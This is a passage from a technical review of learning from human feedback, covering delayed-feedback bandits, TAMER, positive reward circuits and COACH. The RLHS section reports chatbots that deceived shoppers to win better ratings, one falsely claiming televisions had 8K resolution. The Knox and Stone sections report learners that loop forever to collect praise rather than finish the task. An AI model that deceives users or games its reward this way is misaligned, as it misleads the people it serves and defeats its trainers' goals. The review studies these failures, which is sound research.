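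The method did less well elsewhere. At a roundabout it completed 72% of trips, against 61% for HG-DAgger. At an intersection it completed 51.3%, against 52.0%, and reduced early terminations only from 45% to 40%. Other cars in this simulation often crash and block the junction, which limits what any driver can achieve. The highway experiment had more than 2,200 interventions, the most of any test, so its large gain may depend on having plenty of data.

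Zhu and colleagues assume that the expert drives perfectly after taking over. But the *Q-OIL* participants' actions were better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, where 50% would mean no improvement on average. A method that relies on the timing of interventions may therefore need to give less weight to the actions that follow them.

### What a delay costs in theory

Mathematicians have studied delay in a simpler setting, the *bandit problem*. A learner chooses among K actions in each of T rounds, and its choices do not affect later rounds. Its *regret* is the total reward it would have earned by always choosing the best single action, minus the total it earned. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that how much delay increases regret depends on how the rewards are generated.

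In a *stochastic* problem, each action's rewards come from a fixed probability distribution. An old result is then as informative as a new one, and the learner can store results until it needs them. Joulani and colleagues run an ordinary algorithm on the stored results. When it asks for an action with no stored result, the learner repeats that action until a result arrives. The extra regret from this waiting is at most

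Σ Δᵢ Gᵢ

where Δᵢ is how much worse action i is than the best one, and Gᵢ is the expected peak number of results for action i that are outstanding at the same time. Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients and another 50%, and doctors treat 50 more patients before they learn each result. At most about 50 results are outstanding, so delay costs no more than 0.1 × 50 = 5 cures. That limit is the same for a trial of 1,000 patients and one of 100,000.

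In an *adversarial* problem, the rewards can follow any sequence, including one designed to mislead the learner. For a fixed delay of d rounds, Joulani and colleagues' method amounts to running d + 1 copies of an ordinary algorithm in turn, so that each copy has its last result before it acts again. Each copy handles T/(d + 1) rounds. If the regret without delay is about √(KT), the total becomes

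(d + 1) × √(KT/(d + 1)) = √((d + 1)KT)

Delay multiplies the regret by √(d + 1). Joulani and colleagues believed this difference between the two settings was real, but they could not prove that no better bandit algorithm exists.

Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, showed that a better one exists and that the best achievable regret is about √((d + K)T), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, regret is about 316 without delay. With a delay of 90 rounds, the older formula gives 3,017 and the newer one 1,000. The copies are wasteful because each learns only from its own results, whereas a single algorithm can use every result as soon as it arrives.

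The newer formula is of the same order as √(KT) + √(dT), so delay adds a term here too, but unlike in the stochastic case, this term keeps growing with T. When delays vary, their total D replaces dT, and *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2025) gives √(KT) + √D as a limit that no algorithm can beat. *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026) finds that delay adds about √D to the regret in problems where similar actions have similar rewards.

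A human trainer fits neither the stochastic nor the adversarial setting exactly. Someone with steady standards is close to the stochastic case, where delay does little harm. If the standards rise as the learner improves, old feedback goes out of date and the adversarial results are a better guide. All these bounds also assume that each result is labelled with the action it belongs to, and a key press has no such label. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) describes earlier work by Pike-Burke and others on a learner that sees only the total reward arriving in each round. If the learner knows the average delay, its guarantees are comparable to those of Joulani and colleagues. That is encouraging for key presses, although a bandit learner never has to deal with a state that its earlier actions have changed.

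Schlisselberg and colleagues also study delays that depend on the outcome, as when a supervisor reacts faster to a disaster than to a small mistake. If the learner estimates each action separately, the extra regret is still at most about the longest average delay of any action. If it predicts rewards from a weighted sum of n features, as the original TAMER does, the extra regret can be √n times as large, or 10 times with 100 features. This factor of √n does not apply when the delay is independent of the outcome.

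### Predicting a late outcome from early signs

Some outcomes arrive so late that a learner would waste most of its time waiting. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem at the audio service Spotify, where the goal was to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later. The reward was the number of days in a 60-day period on which a listener played the show. A new show has no complete 60-day records, but it soon has records of the first few days.

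The researchers first fitted a statistical model to complete records of older shows, to learn how early listening relates to later listening. For a new show, the model uses the days recorded so far to make a prediction with a margin of uncertainty, and updates both every day. In the theory, the value of the early signs is V, the information they add about a show's true average reward. In the simplest case, the upper bound on regret is multiplied by e^−V, so V = 1 reduces it to 37% of its size without the early signs.

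In simulations with 200 real shows, a learner that waited for complete records did badly for the first 60 days. One that used only whether people came back on the second day kept making serious mistakes. The learner that used all the available days did almost as well as an imaginary one that received the full outcome immediately. This depended on a model fitted to older shows whose full outcomes were already known. When the researchers replaced it with an uninformative model, the learner did no better than the one that waited.

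Spotify then ran a two-month trial on its users. Compared with a system that waited for complete records, the new one increased listening days per displayed recommendation by more than 50% for recent shows and by 7% for all shows.

Second-day listening is a weak sign of lasting interest, but a sign that the learner can manipulate is more dangerous. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, using comparisons of conversations as feedback. The judge chose the better conversation before finding out whether the purchase was any good. A TAMER trainer who praises an action for its expected consequences also judges before seeing the outcome. A chatbot can get a better rating from such a judgement by making the customer too optimistic. One of the trained chatbots claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when neither did.

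Liang and colleagues gave a score of −1 if a purchase lacked what the customer needed, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 if the purchase was suitable, depending on its price. As the chatbot's training continued, satisfaction ratings rose while the average true score fell below zero. When the researchers instead showed the judge a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a comparison, the true score rose above zero. The simulation did not rely on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gained nothing from exaggerating. Another language model played both the customer and the judge in training, but a separate study with people also found that the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes led to better purchases and higher satisfaction.

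When real outcomes are available at a price, the learner can use early signs without treating them as the reward. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, let the learner see the early sign first and then decide whether to pay for the real outcome. If it pays with probability ρ, it records

prediction + (real outcome − prediction)/ρ

and if it does not pay, it records the prediction alone. Suppose the early sign predicts 0.6, the real outcome is 0.8 and ρ = 0.25. The learner records 1.4 a quarter of the time and 0.6 otherwise, which averages 0.8. The average is correct even though the prediction is wrong, but the individual records become noisier as ρ falls. Lee and Kosorok therefore make the learner pay more often when the policies it is considering disagree and the early sign leaves the outcome uncertain.

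The early sign can help with this decision even if it contains no information about which action is better. In one of the paper's examples, the real outcome is usually 0.5 whichever of two actions the learner takes. Only occasionally does the outcome show which action is better, and the early sign identifies those rounds. Suppose they make up 1% of 10,000 rounds and the learner can make at most 50 measurements. If it has to decide whether to measure before seeing the sign, its expected regret is at least 25 in the worse of the two possible cases. If it sees the sign first, it can choose actions at random until the first informative round and measure only that round's outcome, with an expected regret of about 0.5.

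## Should the learner maximize human reward over time?

TAMER is myopic (γ = 0), whereas learners with a hand-written reward rarely use a γ below 0.9. Looking ahead should waste computation if human reward already accounts for an action's consequences. Later experiments by Knox and Stone showed that it can also do much greater harm, because a learner that maximizes its total human reward may earn the most by never finishing the task.

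### How a loop can pay more than the goal

Suppose a robot stands at a junction in a maze. A one-way corridor leads to the goal in three steps, and the trainer gives +1 for each of them. The robot can also walk round a loop, where the trainer's key presses average +0.5 a step. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so no more reward follows. The two returns are

Loop: 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5/(1 − γ)

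Corridor: 1 + γ + γ²

At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth 50 and the corridor 2.97, so the robot circles forever. At γ = 0.7, the loop is worth 1.67 and the corridor 2.19, so it goes to the goal. The robot's choice changes at about γ = 0.79. The trainer could give extra praise at the goal to draw the robot there at γ = 0.99, but the reward for the last step would have to be about 49 instead of 1. At γ = 1, the loop's total reward is infinite, so no finite reward at the goal can exceed it.

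Knox and Stone call such a loop a *positive circuit*, a sequence of actions that returns to its starting state, can be repeated indefinitely and earns positive total reward each time. Researchers had found the same problem in hand-written rewards in the 1990s, but Knox and Stone were, as far as they knew, the first to connect it with rewards from people.

The simplest circuit is a step back followed by a step forward. Imagine a robot one step from the goal, with a trainer who gives +1 for every step forward and ignores steps back. Finishing is worth 1. Stepping back and forth for ever is worth

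γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²)

which is more than 1 as soon as γ exceeds 0.62. To prevent this at γ = 0.99, the trainer has to punish each backward step with at least 0.97, almost as strongly as he or she praises a forward one. A myopic learner needs much less from the trainer. It steps forward because +1 is more than 0.

### People are generous with praise

Whether circuits matter in practice depends on how people give reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. The trainers used a mouse to give Sophie any reward from −1 to +1. On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive. Knox and Stone report that 16 of the 18 gave more positive rewards than negative ones even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was usually at its worst, so Sophie's improvement alone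 doesn't seem to explain the high share of positive rewards.

Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel that a learner needs encouragement, and several trainers said they expected Sophie to learn better from positive feedback. Or the trainers may have stopped punishing Sophie because her algorithm did not visibly react to a negative reward, so punishment seemed to have no effect.

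Knox and Stone found the same tendency in their own records. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER to play Tetris or drive in Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose learners could not clear ten lines a game gave more positive reward than negative.

A learner is likely to go round in circles when people give more reward than punishment, but it can also do so when the two balance. In Ho, Cushman and colleagues' *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), people judged single steps by cartoon dogs that had to reach a house along a path without entering a garden, using a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Reward and punishment balanced almost exactly across all the steps, yet for 38 of the 39 participants, a learner with γ = 0.99 would have earned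 the most by going round in circles.

The circuits came from where people placed their rewards. One group of 16 participants tended to reward any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, so a dog could collect treats by walking up and down it. Another group of 15 mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. A dog could still gain reward from this second pattern by walking most of the way along the path, cutting back through the garden and starting again. That six-step round trip earned an average of +1.20 across all participants.

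Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward to signal which action is correct rather than as something for the learner to accumulate. They also found that participants gave less praise for the intermediate steps once a dog had mastered the route, but did not stop, even after the dog had completed the task perfectly for seven simulated days in a row. This supports TAMER's use of key presses as labels for actions.

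### What happened as γ rose

In a 2015 article in *Artificial Intelligence*, Knox and Stone tested whether positive circuits stop learners from finishing the task. For the first test, they reused the reward models that 19 people had produced while training TAMER in Mountain Car. They froze each model and used it as the reward function for an ordinary reinforcement learner, with 15 values of γ from 0 to 1. Each learner ran for 4,000 episodes, and an episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

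At γ = 1, the car never reached the top in the last 500 episodes with any of the 19 models. At γ = 0.99, the same was true of 18 models. Yet with every model, the car collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched the learners for five of the models at γ = 1, and all five drove round roughly the same circuit until time ran out. Many had driven well at first and then got worse quickly.

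However, these trainers had been teaching a myopic learner, and someone who watched a car circling might punish it more. In the second test, people therefore trained a learner with the same γ that it would use to choose its actions.

That required a learner that could keep up with a changing reward model. Knox and Stone built *VI-TAMER*, which combines TAMER's model of human reward, Ĥ, with a standard planning method called value iteration. The program knows where each action leads, and it repeatedly updates the value of every state:

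V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′)V(s′)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The program picks the action with the highest value of the same expression. When γ = 0, the second term disappears and the method becomes TAMER.

A robot frog had to find water in a maze of 30 cells, and the shortest route took 19 steps. During each step, which lasted about 0.8 seconds, VI-TAMER updated all 30 cells about 40 times, so its behaviour was close to the best possible for what Ĥ currently predicted. If the frog failed to reach the water, the cause was probably the goal of maximizing human reward at that γ, not poor planning.

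Knox and Stone recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly gave each a learner with one of five discount factors. Trainers watched instruction videos, steered the frog themselves and practised before the real session. They pressed one key for reward and another for punishment, and those with the best half of the learners earned 25% more. A session ended when the frog had reached the water five times or after 300 steps. The counts below follow from the group sizes and significance tests that Knox and Stone give:

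| γ | Trainers | Learners that reached the water five times | p, compared with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.0006 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if γ had no effect. Knox and Stone describe a steady decline as γ rose, which would put the seven learners at γ = 0.99 between the last two rows. The groups are too small to show whether γ = 0.7 is any worse than γ = 0, but chance is a poor explanation for the gap between γ = 0 and γ = 1.

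The trainers adapted their feedback to γ. At γ = 0 all of them gave more reward than punishment, while at γ = 0.99 and above most gave more punishment than reward. One trainer at γ = 0.9 noticed that the frog seemed to respond only to the punishment key. Within each group, the learners that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than all the others. As γ rose, learners began to fail at lower ratios.

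This adjustment was not enough for most trainers. Knox and Stone checked the final reward models for circuits and found at least one in 35 of the 42, or 83.3%. (Earlier, the article gives 86.6%, which does not match the count.) Even among trainers who gave more punishment than reward, half had created a circuit. The seven models without one all came from trainers who gave less than 0.63 units of reward per unit of punishment.

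These results also explain why six earlier projects that trained learners with human reward discounted future reward heavily, a pattern nobody had remarked on. They used values of γ from 0.7 to 0.99, mostly well below the usual range. Even with γ at 0.99, a reward one second ahead counted for only 13% of its full value, because that learner took a step every 5 milliseconds.

### Removing the penalty for finishing

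A trainer could avoid positive circuits by giving only negative rewards. The learner would then take the quickest route to any ending that stops the punishment, so it would crash if a crash were closer than the destination. Knox and Stone reject this approach because it takes away the trainer's power to decide which endings are good.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), which first reported the maze experiment, suggested another solution, which was to make the task *continuing*. The tasks so far had been *episodic*, meaning that reaching the goal ends an episode and cuts off all further reward. In a continuing task, the frog reaches the water, returns to the start and goes on collecting reward, so the learner counts rewards from the next trip as a consequence of finishing this one.

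In the junction example, suppose the goal sends the robot straight back to the junction. By taking the corridor, the robot now earns 1 per step forever, which is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. The loop is still worth 50, so the robot heads for the goal. At γ = 0.7 the values are 3.33 and 1.67, and the robot still heads for the goal.

More generally, suppose a trainer is simply generous and adds a constant c to every reward. In a continuing task, this adds the same amount to the return of every policy:

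c + cγ + cγ² + … = c/(1 − γ)

If a trainer adds a positive constant c to the reward at every step, the order of the policies does not change in a continuing task, because every policy gains the same discounted total, c/(1 − γ). In an episodic task, a policy that finishes in n steps gains only c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, finishing in three steps gains about 1.5 and never finishing gains 50, so the added reward discourages the learner from reaching the goal.

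The remedy cancels praise that the trainer spreads evenly, but it cannot correct praise for the wrong actions. Many of the people who rewarded any step onto the dogs' path rewarded steps away from the goal as highly as steps towards it. With such a trainer, the learner still gets as much reward for walking up and down as for finishing.

*Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) repeated the maze experiment as a continuing task with 107 trainers. Success no longer fell as γ rose from 0 to 0.99. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 learners reached the water five times within 300 steps, the highest rate of any group, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. A γ of 1 makes little sense in a task without an end, because any route with a positive average reward has an infinite total. Learners that did well now tended to have received more praise. Knox and Stone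 describe the result at γ = 0.99 as the first successful case of a learner looking far ahead with reward from a live trainer.

### What the far-sighted learners had learned

Although success rates are similar, the main argument for a high γ is that the trainer can specify just the goal, rather than what a myopic learner should do in every state. A trainer could in principle reward only arrival at the water. A learner with γ = 0.99 would then plan the route, while a learner with γ = 0 would have no reason to prefer any direction until it was next to the water.

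Trainers need not use this freedom. Someone who gives +1 for each step along the right route and −1 for every other step communicates only the route, and some participants described teaching roughly this way. So Knox and Stone tested what the successful learners had learned, without training them further.

In the first test, the frog started from each of ten cells off the best route. Learners trained with a higher discount factor γ reached the water within 100 steps more often, and 18 of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99 did so from all ten cells. Some of the difference could be due to how often the learners had visited these cells during training, which may have varied with the discount factor.

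Next they blocked the best route two cells before the water, so the frog had to find a way round. They set the predicted reward for moving into the blocked cell to zero, because the learner could not know what the trainer would think of it. Nine of the 19 learners with γ = 0.99 still reached the water, as did one of 14 with γ = 0.9 and one of 12 with γ = 1. None with γ below 0.9 did. This is the better evidence that some far-sighted learners had acquired something like a goal. But more than half of them failed, so the reward they had received probably described the route in large part.

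### Why the problem comes back in larger tasks

VI-TAMER updates every state many times between actions, which is easy with 30 cells but impossible in most real tasks. Practical algorithms mostly update states that the learner has visited or could soon reach. To see how this affects learning from human reward, Knox and Stone built a version that simulates possible 40-step paths from the frog's current position and updates only the values along them. They kept the continuing task and the γ of 0.99.

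Performance dropped sharply. Half of the VI-TAMER learners had found the water by step 70, but with the local updates this took until step 250. Knox and Stone think the cause is again the trainer's generosity. All values start at zero. Most rewards are positive, so the cells near the frog soon have values above zero, while distant cells stay at zero because the program has not updated them. Staying nearby then seems like the best plan. The frog never gets close to the water, so the trainer never has a chance to reward the steps that lead to it.

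The local version also made fewer updates per step, typically 589 compared with 4,800. Knox and Stone doubt that this mattered much, because each cell offers four moves, so four times as many updates would extend the search by less than one step.

Starting with high values could fix this by making unvisited cells look attractive, but the frog would then explore the whole maze against the trainer's wishes. A trainer who sees the learner ignoring feedback may get confused or give up. In 2015 Knox and Stone were a little more hopeful about a milder version, in which the learner starts from an estimate of the average reward, but they did not test it.

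Making the maze task continuing brought no clear benefit when the learner used local updates. It did help in Mountain Car, where Knox and Stone reran the 19 stored reward models with a learner that also updates locally. At γ = 0.99, the car reached the top an average of 153 steps sooner in the continuing version than in the episodic one, but results were still poor above γ = 0.9. The best average, at γ = 0.7, was only 8 steps better than at γ = 0, a difference that could easily be chance.

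A last experiment added a pit to the maze that sent the frog back to the start and was closer to the start than the water was. VI-TAMER again did best when the task was continuing, but in the episodic version the learner with local updates did better. Both learners were maximizing human reward, and a weaker planner is less likely to find a circuit with net positive reward, so it may reach the water by chance instead.

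Knox and Stone recommend a myopic learner for practical use, and the evidence supports them wherever the learner cannot plan over the whole task. However, a myopic learner takes more work to train. A person can correct every wrong turn in a maze of 30 cells, but a larger task has many more situations in which the trainer must show which action is best, and a blocked road can make much of that teaching useless. A far-sighted learner could save the trainer this work, but so far it has done so reliably only in a small, fully known maze that restarts when the learner reaches the goal.

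The danger also depends on how a task ends. If an episode ends only in failure, as when a car on an endless highway crashes, generous praise gives a far-sighted learner a reason to keep going, which is what the trainer wants. A learner can also use other rewards besides human reward. GUIDE, which was also far-sighted, used the game's own reward as well as the trainers' praise, so it did not depend on praise alone to make the goal worth reaching.

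## Do people judge the action or the learner's progress?

TAMER assumes that a trainer has one number in mind for each action in each state. A lane change that earns +1 early in training should earn about +1 in the same traffic an hour later. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption and found that people may praise or punish the same action depending on how the learner behaved before. They call this *policy-dependent feedback* and built a learning algorithm around it.

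### One step, three histories

Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow goal as fast as possible without crossing green cells. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants moved a slider whose labels ran from a mild electric shock to treats, and the researchers recorded its position as a number from −50 to 50.

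The dog followed a script and ignored the feedback. On its first two trips it behaved as the participant expected. On the third trip, every dog took the alright route, so all the participants rated the same first step from the same place:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

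On average, participants praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it was not. The group that saw an improvement differed significantly from each of the other two (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. Its mean is far below its median, so some participants must have punished the step even though the dog had improved.

TAMER's model cannot represent this pattern because its inputs, the state and the action, are identical in all three rows, so it makes the same prediction for each. Knox and Stone expected trainers' standards to rise and recommended a model that keeps changing. Such a model can adapt to the trainer's new standard in states the learner keeps visiting, but its predictions for other states still reflect the old one.

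Trainers usually give less feedback as training goes on, but tiredness could explain that. *How Humans Teach Agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) tested what happens when a learner deliberately chooses worse actions after its trainer's feedback becomes less frequent. The mistakes increased the rate of feedback, so tiredness cannot be the whole explanation. MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment gives stronger evidence, because every group rated the step on the third trip, when all participants had done the same amount of work.

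### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human reward resembles the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). V(s) is what the learner's current policy achieves from state s. It rises as the learner improves, so the same action then scores lower.

Suppose three actions in one state have long-run values of 2, 5 and 8, and the learner already behaves perfectly everywhere else. V(s) is close to the value of whichever action it usually takes:

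| Usual action | V(s) | Advantage of worst | Advantage of second-best | Advantage of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 2 | 0 | +3 | +6 |
| Second-best | 5 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Best | 8 | −6 | −3 | 0 |

The trainer praises the second-best action while the learner is doing badly, gives no feedback once that action is a habit, and punishes it after the learner has found something better. Animal trainers deliberately change their feedback in this way. Praise for the best action also fades to zero as the learner adopts it, so the trainer can stop pressing keys when the behaviour is right.

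Within each row, the advantages rank the actions correctly because the same V(s) is subtracted from each value, but this doesn't hold across rows. For example, a model that stores +3 for the second-best action from early training and 0 for the best action from later training will rank the second-best action higher.

The dog experiment only partly fits this theory. If a dog always takes the alright route, its usual step has an advantage of zero, but participants gave that step −18.3. They may have expected the dog to improve by the third trip and judged it against that expectation. Participants in Ho and colleagues' 2019 study also kept praising steps a dog had mastered, when the advantage would again be zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes an advantage as the more appropriate representation of human feedback. There is good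 evidence that feedback depends on the learner's history, but the advantage only approximates this dependence.

### From key presses to a policy

The algorithm, COACH (*Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans*), changes the policy directly, without modeling the trainer's reward. It uses a *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters θ raises the expected return fastest.

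For one state, that direction is

Σ Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

where the sum runs over the actions, and ∇π(a | s) is how much the probability of action a changes with each parameter. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. Subtracting V(s) from every Q(s, a) therefore leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ V(s) ∇π(a | s) = V(s) × 0 = 0

That turns Q into A. The learner gets feedback only on the action it takes, and it takes some actions more often than others. Dividing by the action's probability corrects for this on average:

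Σ A(s, a) ∇π(a | s) = E[A(s, a) ∇π(a | s)/π(a | s)]

COACH then puts the human reward, f, in place of the advantage:

new θ = θ + α × f × ∇π(a | s)/π(a | s)

Other actor-critic algorithms train a second model, the critic, to judge the policy's actions. In COACH the trainer is the critic.

The highway car that moves right 60% of the time and stays in its lane 40% shows the effect. Suppose the policy has one preference number for each action, and the softmax formula turns these into probabilities. With α = 0.1, feedback of +2 for moving right raises that preference by 0.1 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and lowers the other by the same amount. The car now moves right 64% of the time. If it had instead stayed in its lane and received −3, it would now move right 68% of the time.

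The trainer's feedback doesn't have to equal the advantage exactly, because the same algebra cancels any amount that is the same for every action in a state. A trainer who adds half a point to all feedback still moves the policy in the right direction on average. If the average feedback is Q(s, a) minus such an amount, COACH approaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. A real trainer cannot see the policy's probabilities and has to estimate them by watching.

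### Shifting and stretching the feedback

For fast tasks, MacGlashan and colleagues added two mechanisms. The first is a fixed time shift. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the program matched each press with the action six steps (0.198 seconds) earlier. This is close to the low end of the 0.2 to 0.8 seconds they gave as the typical delay.

The second mechanism, an *eligibility trace*, lets one press affect a series of actions. The program keeps a running total, e, and updates it on every step:

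e ← λe + ∇π(a | s)/π(a | s)

The state and action here are from six steps ago. When a press arrives, the program changes θ by α × f × e. The parameter λ sets how quickly the weight of older actions fades. At λ = 0.95, an action 0.8 seconds before the press has about 40% of the weight of one 0.2 seconds before it. TAMER divides a single unit of credit among recent actions, whereas a trace credits all of them without dividing a fixed total.

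The trainer could also choose a much longer trace. The +1 and −1 buttons used λ = 0.95, but a third button gave +4 with λ = 0.9999. With that setting, an action from two minutes earlier keeps about 70% of its weight, so the button reinforces nearly everything the robot has done in the session.

### Five behaviours on a robot

The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. It could move forwards or backwards, turn either way or do nothing. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to teach it five behaviours with a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder:

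- *Push–pull*: approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- *Hide*: turn away from a distant ball and back away from a near one.
- *Ball following*: go to the ball.
- *Alternate*: travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
- *Cylinder navigation*: go to the cylinder.

COACH learned each behaviour in under two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking it. TAMER learned the first three but failed at the other two, which the trainer taught in stages. For the alternate behaviour, the trainer first taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away when close, then to do the same with the cylinder. While learning about the cylinder, TAMER forgot part of what it had learned about the ball, and the robot drifted off course.

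To teach the robot to go to a cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed the +4 reward button. With COACH, the robot then went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER credited only actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before a press, so it could not reinforce the whole trip.

MacGlashan and colleagues also constructed a case in which praising a behaviour made TAMER abandon it. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay with a rapid burst of presses on the reward button, which TAMER added together into a large reward, and then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed, but it moved forward after the trainer pressed the button once.

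Suppose TAMER predicts a reward of 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward. If the trainer presses +1 once for staying, TAMER lowers its prediction for staying, because 1 is less than 4. An update that closes half the gap brings the prediction down to 2.5, so moving forward now has the higher predicted reward. Under COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely.

The problem is taking the size of the reward literally. Three years earlier, *Learning Something from Nothing* had argued that robots should treat human feedback as categories rather than numerical values and allow for differences in how people train. In their survey, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues describe later evidence of such differences. Some people mainly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, others mainly punish mistakes, and some give little feedback. Silence therefore means different things from different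 trainers, and COACH does not use it.

The robot results are qualitative. The only trainer was a co-author, who phased out praise and varied its size in the way COACH is designed for. A trainer who always gave the same reward for the same behaviour might have found much less difference between the two methods.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to neural networks that learn from images in the game Minecraft. This version learned to reach a gold block and patrol a room after fewer than a hundred button presses and 10 to 15 minutes of training. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it stopped often while patrolling and sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned. Again, two of the authors were the trainers.

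The original COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action, whatever the trainer pressed. This can happen because, when a softmax policy takes an action with probability 0.999, the update multiplies the feedback for that action's preference by only 0.001, so punishment barely changes the preference. Arumugam and colleagues added a constant push towards equal probabilities, which lets a few presses change the preferred action.

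### When the updates converge

No algorithm handled every kind of feedback well in a 2017 simulation by MacGlashan and colleagues. A learner had to cross an 8-by-5 grid while avoiding a row of bad cells, and a program gave one of three kinds of feedback. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q(s, a), took future feedback into account, with γ = 0.99.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
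|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own reward | Learned the task | Sometimes failed | Did poorly without a trace, reasonably with λ = 0.9 |
| +1 for each correct action | Did poorly because of positive circuits | Did best | Did slightly worse than TAMER |
| The current advantage | Was slow, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Never improved in 29% of runs | Did best |

The last row overstates what COACH could gain from real trainers, because the program calculated the advantage exactly from the learner's policy. The TAMER version added each reward to a running total instead of adjusting a prediction towards the reward, so Knox and Stone's method may not fail in the same way.

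Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined the same question mathematically in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* and found a flaw in COACH when the trainer gives immediate rewards. The algorithm has no discount factor, so it acts as if γ = 1. In one example, going left brings a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right brings 10 at once. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5 the learner should go right, but COACH still goes left because left is worth 14 without discounting.

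Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t of an episode by γᵗ and lets the trace accumulate without fading. Shah and colleagues prove that it converges under three kinds of feedback:

1. *Reward feedback* gives the immediate reward of each action. The trace passes later rewards back to earlier actions, so each action gets credit for its discounted return.
2. *Advantage feedback* compares each action with the current policy. Later advantages average zero under that policy, so the trace adds noise but no bias. The original COACH should converge here too.
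3. *Policy feedback* gives 1 if the action matches the trainer's intended policy and 0 otherwise. Matching it on every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and any mismatch removes a term.

The third proof assumes that feedback continues forever. If feedback stops at the goal, the learner can collect more reward by repeating a loop of actions with net positive feedback than by finishing, and the proof does not rule this out. E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback in a simulated 10-by-10 grid, but both the proofs and the simulation assume a consistent trainer. Convergence means only that small changes no longer improve the policy, which may still be much worse than the best one.

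### Fifty trainers and their changing ratings

GUIDE, from 2024, tested 50 trainers but used their feedback in the way MacGlashan and colleagues had warned against. It added each person's continuous rating to the game's own reward and maximized the total. While the person was rating, a neural network learned to predict the ratings from the state and action. After 10 minutes the person left, and the network supplied the ratings for another 10 minutes. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assumed that feedback is a fixed function of state and action, which the dog experiment contradicts.

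In the two maze games, GUIDE still had a success rate up to 30 percentage points higher than the same algorithm without a trainer. The game's reward probably helped it keep learning the right behavior when the ratings changed.

Trainers also differed in how well they taught. Before the sessions, they took six short tests of skills such as reacting quickly and mentally rotating objects. The 15 trainers with the highest scores produced better learners than the whole group did. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 7.522 between test ranking and performance, but a correlation cannot exceed 1, so the strength of the relationship is unclear.

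Pref-GUIDE (2025) reused these recordings and the partly trained learners. Ji and Chen extended the period after the trainer leaves to 15 minutes for Bowling and 50 minutes for the maze games, and otherwise changed only the reward used in that period. Their 5-second comparisons are based on the idea that a rating can be a poor measure of absolute quality and still show which of two nearby moments the trainer preferred.

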